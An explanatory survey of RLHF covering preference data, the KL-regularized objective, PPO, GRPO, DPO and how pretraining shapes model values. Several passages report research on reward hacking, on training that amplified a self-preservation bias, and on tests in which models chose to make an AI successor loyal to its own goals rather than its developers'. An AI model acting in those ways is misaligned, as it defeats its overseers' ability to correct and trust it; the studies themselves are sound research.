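RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness, while the held-out pairs test agreement with raters. By design, it does not use human preference to define the right answer. It uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions, for example, and two language models to judge factual accuracy. A reward model that perfectly reproduced its raters' choices would lose points wherever those raters had been fooled. One strong 2025 reward model scored 93.7 on the first RewardBench but only 70.6 on a test made from real human preferences.

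A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-n selection better than in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-n, where the reward model picks the best of n finished answers (here 16), and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Weak reward models gave poor results, but among the decent ones a higher score made little difference, and some of the top scorers did badly because they had been built from a different starting model than the one being trained.

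*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### Preference data from 2020 to 2026

The early data sets came from small groups of people who worked closely with the researchers:

| Data set | Comparisons | Raters | Judgments per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | 64,832 pairs | at least 36 | usually one |
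| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 prompts, 4 to 9 ranked answers each | about 40 | usually one |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 pairs | over 6,400 | three to five |

In the summarization project, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data, close to the InstructGPT figure. The measured gains were still large. Raters gave a perfect 7 out of 7 to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Separately hired raters, whose choices were not used in training, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. All these gains were measured by human judgments, so anything that regularly misleads raters in a model's favor would also count as a gain.

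Newer projects have stricter requirements for their raters. HelpSteer3-Preference recruited people from 77 countries and regions and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. In the 2026 project on research reports, at least three people judged each pair, and the guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes per judgment. Typical RLHF data still has only one judgment per pair. To imitate it, *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four judgments for each pair in its data set.

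HelpSteer3-Preference reports very high agreement between raters, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because of filtering. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed best on each pair of responses. If even those were far apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some raters had missed something important. Both are reasonable grounds for wanting cleaner data, but the reward model never trains on the cases where people differed most.

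Language models now also do much of the labeling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. People carefully checked a small set using search engines and AI tools. Language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples, and the process focused on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, software filtered the rest without human involvement. The resulting reward models used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and beat earlier open ones, which suggests that better data mattered more than a more sophisticated loss.

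Developers can label some pairs without a judge. For example, to teach a model to follow the instruction "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can generate one poem with the instruction in the prompt and one without it, and mark the first as preferred.

How the leading companies combine these sources is unknown. According to Lambert, even a small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000 and lasts about six weeks. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has published all its human preference data together with its collection methods.

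### What the fitting assumes

Fitting one score to many people's choices assumes that they all value answers the same way. In the 70% example, the Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.85 higher than B for everyone and attributes the minority's choices to chance. But the same split would arise if 70% of people always chose A because it was brief and 30% always chose B because it was detailed. The fitted difference would still be 0.85, even though nobody would have a mild preference for A.

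On a single scale, the preferences between A and B and between B and C also determine the preference between A and C. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C. But a real group's preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores can fit. If three raters rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

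Asking people to repeat their comparisons helps separate random variation from differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people did so after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time, as one would expect if they picked their usual favorite four times out of five. The test covered only 75 comparisons, but it suggests that much disagreement comes from people's own inconsistency.

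The fitting also assumes that raters' errors are unrelated to the content of the answers, apart from being more common when the scores are close. Errors like that average out. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. If people tend to choose the more confident of two answers even when it is wrong, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and adding more raters with the same tendency will only reinforce this.

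Finally, the score can measure the quality of an answer only if raters have the information they need to judge it. InstructGPT's raters saw a prompt and some answers, but not where the customer planned to use them. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of raters' choices more precise, but it can't make up for information that none of them had.

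## How the model is trained to score well

The last step of RLHF adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, on average, with the reward model. The reward model learned from the kinds of answers its raters compared, and its scores for very different text are unreliable, so pushing the score as high as possible would be a mistake. Developers therefore reward high scores but also penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point.

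### The objective

For a policy π, the goal is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average (written E) of the reward model's scores r(x, y) for the policy's answers y to the training prompts x.

The second term is the penalty. π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

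KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over the policy's answers, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. It grows when the policy often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps the policy's language reasonable and close to the text on which the reward model was trained. Second, without it, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors, raising the score while real quality falls.

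The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the penalty is a sum with one term per token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.2, the penalty for that token is β · ln 2, or about 0.35 when β is 0.5. The reward usually arrives only once, at the end of the answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains.

### The ideal solution

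This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives line by line. The first step is to put the penalty inside the average, so that the policy maximizes the average of r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Dividing by −β turns this into minimizing the average of

log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It isn't quite one, because the denominators for all possible answers don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that, and since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the change only adds a constant. What remains is a true KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

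π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *EXACT* (2026) includes a different proof that no other policy does as well.

Suppose only two answers are possible. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, A's weight stays at 0.7 · exp(0) = 0.7, while B's becomes 0.3 · exp(2) ≈ 2.22. Dividing by their sum, 2.92, gives 0.24 and 0.76. Smaller values of β make the shift much larger:

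| β | B's weight is multiplied by | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

At β = 0.5, a policy that always chose B would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.40. The ideal policy earns only 0.76 but has a penalty of 0.22, for a total of 0.54.

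Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. So the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores does no harm here. Their scale matters, though, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a generalized form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about which answer to give, and exp(reward/β) serves as the evidence. The same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

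Real training runs do not jump straight to this solution, and the path they take can affect the result. Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the current policy and continue training. In theory, k rounds of this at a given β give the same result as one round at β/k, so two rounds at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.25. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this equivalence. In its experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β.

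### Best-of-n: selection without training

The ideal solution has a simple formula, but it is impossible to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens. Practical methods work from samples instead.

The simplest method is best-of-n, which samples n answers and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. In the two-answer example, best-of-4 gives B unless all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.7⁴ = 0.24. It therefore gives B 76% of the time, the same as the ideal policy at β = 0.5. Best-of-9 gives B 96% of the time, about the same as the ideal policy at β = 0.25. With more than two possible answers the match is less exact, but a larger n still acts like a smaller β.

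Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, so nothing can go wrong in training, and a developer can stop at any time. But the model must generate n answers to every request, and the method is inefficient at finding rare answers. If the model writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 will include one only 1.6% of the time.

Developers can make the gain permanent by fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling. Meta did six rounds of this with Llama 3 in 2024, each followed by DPO, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers, and did no reinforcement learning in which the model learned continuously from its own new attempts.

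### PPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. It belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, which sample an answer, measure how good it was, and shift the parameters to make its tokens more or less likely. One round of PPO has five steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the software subtracts the KL charge for each token.
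3. A value network, which is another large language model, estimates at every token how much reward is still to come.
4. The software calculates each token's advantage, which is how much better things turned out than the value network predicted.
5. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Then the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

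Training uses the advantage, which is an answer's score minus the expected score, to reduce noise. If two answers score 3 and 5, training on the raw scores would make both more likely. With an expected score of 4, their advantages are −1 and +1, so training makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely.

Sampling is slow, so developers often take several training steps on one batch, and the policy starts to differ from the version that wrote the answers. PPO measures this difference with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, if a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, it stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.12, until the next batch. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. A token whose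 probability has moved in the wrong direction still contributes in full.

Clipping discourages large changes to the model within one batch, while the KL penalty reduces its total drift from the reference model, which could otherwise become large over thousands of small steps.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that clipping can keep a model from learning a rare token that begins an important step of reasoning, because the token can reach the limit almost at once and then stop contributing to training. Two newer variants address this. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer, and CISPO limits the weight of each token without cutting any token off.

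PPO's main drawback is its size, since it needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, and *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that the value network's estimates can be wrong.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removes the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average serves as the expected score:

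advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy tries a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The rest of the procedure, including the clipping, is much like PPO's.

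GRPO saves memory and computation by dropping the value network, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of related training methods, lists this as one of GRPO's main limitations. If an answer contains nine sound steps and one mistake, the training signal doesn't identify which step was wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias by dropping the division, but this gives less weight to hard problems that the model solved only once, where it may have the most to learn.

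Length introduces another bias. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so when two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, each token of a 1,000-token answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token answer. Depending on the details, this can encourage needlessly long reasoning even if no rater ever preferred a long answer.

Lambert reports that many developers who use GRPO to train reasoning turn the KL penalty off. In one run, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small model on math problems with eight answers per prompt and no penalty. The reason is presumably that a check against a known correct answer is much harder to game than a reward model. With β = 0, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and only the limits of the training procedure keep the model near its starting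 point.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the ideal solution in reverse. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards, and both rewards contain the same Z(x) term, so the part that nobody can compute cancels. Putting the policy in place of the reward model gives a loss for each preference pair:

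loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Each π is the probability of that answer given the prompt. Training on this loss requires only the preference pairs and the reference model's probabilities, which the developer can calculate once and store. It doesn't require a separate reward model or new answers.

In the two-answer example, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 raised the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.76 and lowered that of A from 0.7 to 0.24. The formula gives 0.5 · ln(0.76/0.3) − 0.5 · ln(0.24/0.7) = 1, which is the difference in reward. A reward difference of 1 means 73% of raters prefer B. If DPO trained a model on these raters' choices, the loss would be lowest when the model matched the ideal policy's probabilities.

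The loss depends only on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. For example, training might lower the rejected answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.1 and the chosen answer's from 0.3 to 0.2. The loss falls because the rejected answer lost more, and the remaining 0.7 goes to answers that no rater compared. Lambert cites a real training run of a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the chosen answers gained on the rejected ones while their own probability drifted down.

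DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, usually collected before training. If the policy starts producing a new kind of bad answer during training, no pair in the data will correct it. PPO and GRPO would sample such answers and score them, but this helps only if the reward model gives them low scores.

### Costs, weaknesses and use in 2026

| Method | Needs | Main cost | Characteristic weakness |
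|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Reward model | n answers for every request | Seldom finds rare answers |
| PPO | Reward model, reference model, value network | Memory and computing for four large models | Errors in the value estimates |
| GRPO | A reward and several answers per prompt | Generating the groups | One advantage for every token |
| DPO | Preference pairs, reference model | Low; no answers to generate | Cannot correct what the pairs do not contain |

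PPO and GRPO can also get rewards from a program that checks the model's output, instead of from a reward model. All four methods inherit any errors in the preferences or rewards they use.

DPO's low cost made it popular after its publication in May 2023, when many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. It remains common in smaller open projects such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, often with a language model rather than a person choosing the preferred answer. Lambert says it produces a solid model but not the best one. Timbers told Interconnects that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after DeepSeek R1, and that developers moved preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning instead. He suspects that this shift is partly fashion. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage and, he says, gained a great deal from it.

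Among models with published recipes, large-scale training in 2026 relies mostly on GRPO and related methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a typical way of merging specialist models. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists with GRPO, in areas such as math and coding, and combined them through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of the relevant specialist. The training goal is to reduce the KL divergence between the student and the specialist, whereas RLHF uses KL divergence to keep the model from drifting too far from the reference model.

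Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Skills learned in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to decay in the next, so separate specialists are easier to train. A specialist can also give feedback on every token, while a reward is one number for the whole attempt. For Alibaba's Qwen3, distilling a large model into small ones took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

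Lambert lists Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the models built by merging specialists in this way. The reports on Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 describe other approaches. The companies with the strongest models publish too little to show how much they still use PPO or any other method.

### Which values this can strengthen

In the ideal solution, an answer with a reference probability of zero keeps that probability however high its reward. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice the limit comes from sampling. With one answer to each of InstructGPT's roughly 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts, a kind of answer that appears once in a million would have a 3% chance of turning up. Raters would probably never have compared such an answer, so the reward model's score for it would be unreliable. If a model's career advice always assumes that people should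 stay in their profession, human feedback has little chance of teaching it to suggest leaving.

This limit is less strict over a long training run. Raising the probability of one kind of answer also raises that of similar ones, so the next batch may include variations that the original model would almost never have written. Reinforcement learning can therefore reach new behavior, as long as the intermediate answers also earn rewards.

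Optimization can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 70% of raters prefer the first. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives that answer 70% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, it gives that answer 99.98% of the time.

Traits that merely accompany high reward grow as well. Suppose half of a model's answers are accurate and half are formal in tone, and the two usually go together:

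| Kind of answer | Reference model | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and formal | 40% | 70% |
| Accurate and informal | 10% | 18% |
| Inaccurate and formal | 10% | 2% |
| Inaccurate and informal | 40% | 10% |

The reward here is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of tone. The share of accurate answers rises from 50% to 88%, as intended, but the share of formal answers also rises, from 50% to 73%. Agreement with the user would rise in the same way if agreeable answers tended to score well.

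The model in this example became more formal because of a pattern in its earlier writing, which came from pretraining and fine-tuning. The raters didn't value formality or mistake it for accuracy, and they may not have noticed it. Distillation would then pass the habit on to the student, which learns to match all of the specialist's probabilities, including those that have nothing to do with accuracy.

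## What pretraining contributes to the values of the finished model

### Choices behind the unlabeled text

Pretraining text has no labels, but people decide what goes into it. Most of it comes from crawls, in which software downloads billions of web pages. A crawl collects writing only from people who publish online, and it also picks up spam and duplicates. Developers therefore filter the pages, which requires them to decide what counts as good text.

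Developers commonly filter web pages by training a classifier to distinguish a trusted collection from ordinary pages, then keeping the pages that most resemble the trusted ones. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the trusted text for GPT-3 included books, English Wikipedia and a collection called WebText. WebText consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so their taste influenced which other pages GPT-3 learned from.

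*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that this kind of filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment". The researchers rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. If people who write differently also tend to think differently, the filter changes the mix of opinions too, even though it doesn't select for opinions directly.

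Filters for offensive text bring raters' judgments into training well before RLHF. A widely used one, the Perspective API, was trained on people's ratings. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) points out that the API marks some neutral text as toxic and reflects its raters' norms.

Language models can also judge the quality of texts. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had a model compare pairs of texts on writing style, required expertise, factual content and educational value. They then trained a second model to turn the comparisons into scores, much as developers build a reward model, and used the scores to choose 30 billion tokens out of 260 billion. It was important to keep some variety rather than take only the top-scoring texts.

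Criteria like these favor certain kinds of writing. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), news and explanatory articles had the highest share of text that a classifier rated as high quality. Outsiders often can't check what a particular filter did. *AboutMe* (2024), which examined ten filters, notes that developers sometimes describe their filters too vaguely for others to reproduce them.

### Reward models start with leanings of their own

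Because a reward model starts as a copy of a language model, pretraining can affect the reward as well as the model that learns from it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score many possible one-word answers to 54 variations on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing instead.

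The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the scores depended on the question as well as the words. The differences were of medium size, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). In one pair of reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

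These preferences are relative. The ten highest-scoring tokens for a Llama-based model included, on average, 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Those for a Gemma-based model averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the origin of the difference. They compared the probabilities that a small Llama chat model and a small Gemma chat model assigned to the same words, then repeated the comparison with their base models. The same difference appeared in both comparisons.

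They also used the formula for the ideal policy in reverse, as DPO does, to calculate what reward would turn one model into another, and weighted the result toward words the models were likely to use. The reward for turning the small Gemma chat model into the Llama one was highest for "Freedom" out of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

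This evidence suggests that the difference arose during pretraining, but outsiders cannot tell which documents or filters were responsible because neither Meta nor Google has released its pretraining text.

Existing reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama and Gemma chat models, using identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. In other runs, which used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection, more data narrowed the gap further, and offsetting it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs.

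More training data did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion more strongly than those built on Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and Llama reward models persisted at the largest data size. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

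By this standard, HelpSteer3-Preference is small, though the far larger collection behind Skywork-Reward-V2 may be enough to remove this difference. Other values might need more data, especially if raters' comparisons rarely involve them. A choice between two recipes or two pieces of code provides little evidence about how much the rater values love or freedom. When the comparisons don't determine a score, the starting model presumably does, so two developers who start from different models could use the same human judgments and still train toward different values.

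The study covers few model families and mostly one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. The controlled runs started from chat models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores but didn't train chatbots on them, so their results don't show whether a Llama-based assistant would give more individualistic career advice.

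### A bias that comes with good answers

The model being trained also shapes the preference data, because it often writes the answers that raters compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what happens when a model's better answers share an irrelevant trait. They built a starting model so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 stood in for the raters and ranked answers by how helpful and harmless they were.

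The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-16. But when two answers were otherwise similar, the judge chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on the judge's rankings gave the answer with "AI" the higher score in 77% of such pairs.

Human judges produced similar data. In 36% of their pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in about 1% only the rejected answer did.

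As with the formal tone in the earlier example, nobody wanted this bias or mistook the word for quality. The judges correctly chose the better answers, but the reward model learned to favor the word along with the quality.

A better reward model would not necessarily help. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that, in matched pairs, gave lower scores to answers containing the word. Best-of-n selection still made the word more common, because the best available answers contained it.

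The effect depended on how closely the bias was linked to quality. When the link was weak, best-of-16 raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33%, but when there was no link, the share didn't rise. Nine other biases also grew under best-of-n, including promoting a brand, claiming that one gender is superior, and seeking self-preservation.

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons held the bias down by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist such errors limited the bias to 59% and 67%, again with smaller gains in quality.

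Because the researchers built the correlation into their model, the 100% figure shows what RLHF can do under unfavorable conditions and doesn't measure how biased current chatbots are. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether ordinary training produces such correlations. There is a hint that it might in earlier work they cite, which found that reward models trained to favor truthful statements can also show political bias.

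### Does later training create behavior or select it?

How much these inherited leanings matter depends partly on what later training can add. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when talking with people.

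"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. The test used a Llama base model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. In 43% of cases, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's, and in 65%, at least as good as those of an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Only 13 of the training examples were about safety, but the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

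That is impressive for 1,000 examples, but GPT-4 still won the other 57% of comparisons. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial.

Since 2025, much of the dispute has been about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where researchers can count correct answers. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it already has the ability, and reinforcement learning only has to make success more frequent.

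Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the results. The researchers checked 25 hard problems that a base model had answered correctly and found sound reasoning for 24 of them.

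Other work supports this view. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts at each problem could solve all 29 that reinforcement learning had apparently fixed. Much longer training did improve reasoning modestly. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that specifying the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring it close to its reinforcement-trained counterpart. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), models had learned several patterns from a known mixture of pretraining text, and reinforcement learning amplified one of them while the others collapsed.

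The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know everything in the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on an invented puzzle about rewriting strings of letters. In pretraining, it learned single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". A length limit left no room to solve the hardest problems one step at a time, and the pretrained model solved no problems from the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that were absent from its pretraining data, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

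Both sides may be right about different tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning only made the models succeed more reliably. But when they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the models' usual reach, the models learned to solve problems they had previously failed in 128 attempts.

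The experiments also varied how often pretraining included simple problems with a different kind of story. Reinforcement learning could build on this exposure when the new stories made up 1% of the text, but it failed when they made up 0.1% or were absent.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer to the question depends on what the base model can already do. In Qu's experiments, models that could reliably perform every step sometimes still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward.

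These studies mostly concern problems with right answers, so they apply to values only by analogy. Pretraining text includes people defending most common values, and RLHF probably selects among these more than it creates new ones. But if filters have removed nearly all the text from some group, raters may have as little to reinforce as Zhang and colleagues did at 0.1%.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the values that models expressed during later training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

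Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed answers quickly. One Llama model, fine-tuned on real conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of this change happened in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on a synthetic set of instructions instead hardly increased neutral answers but raised supportive ones by 15 points.

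Preference training usually changed the model's values less, because the two answers in a standard preference pair tend to express similar values, though PPO still raised supportive answers on climate change by 20 points. When the researchers used pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's stance.

The study did not examine pretraining, but it shows that a base model's stance on a political question can be easy to change. This is compatible with the lasting differences between Llama and Gemma reward models. Later training may quickly change explicit stances when its examples cover the same topic, while leanings that the later data rarely addresses may remain.

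### Changing the pretraining text

Developers can also change what the model reads during pretraining. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues pretrained models in line with human preferences, and Christian and colleagues report that this worked better than aligning them only afterward. In 2025, other groups found that filtering the pretraining text or adding safeguards made models more resistant to attacks.

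In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of that text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

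The tests asked each model to choose between two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any later training:

| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
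| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit remained after SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the examples lowered average capability scores by two to four percentage points.

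Unexpectedly, after the same later training, the model that had been trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. Their tests used only two-choice questions, and they did not try reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Researchers disagree about how early such text needs to appear. In the same study, adding it only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as using it throughout. After later training, 15.2% of choices were misaligned when the text was added late, compared with 13.2% when it was used throughout.

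In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person reflections based on a written constitution, and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They found that timing mattered. When the reflections appeared from the start, a model with 3 billion parameters followed the constitution more closely and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar dilemmas. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while models without early reflections favored learning and creativity.

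Adding the same reflections only near the end had little effect on any of this, but it made the model at least as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its safeguards) as starting early did. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller experiment to 19 in the larger one.

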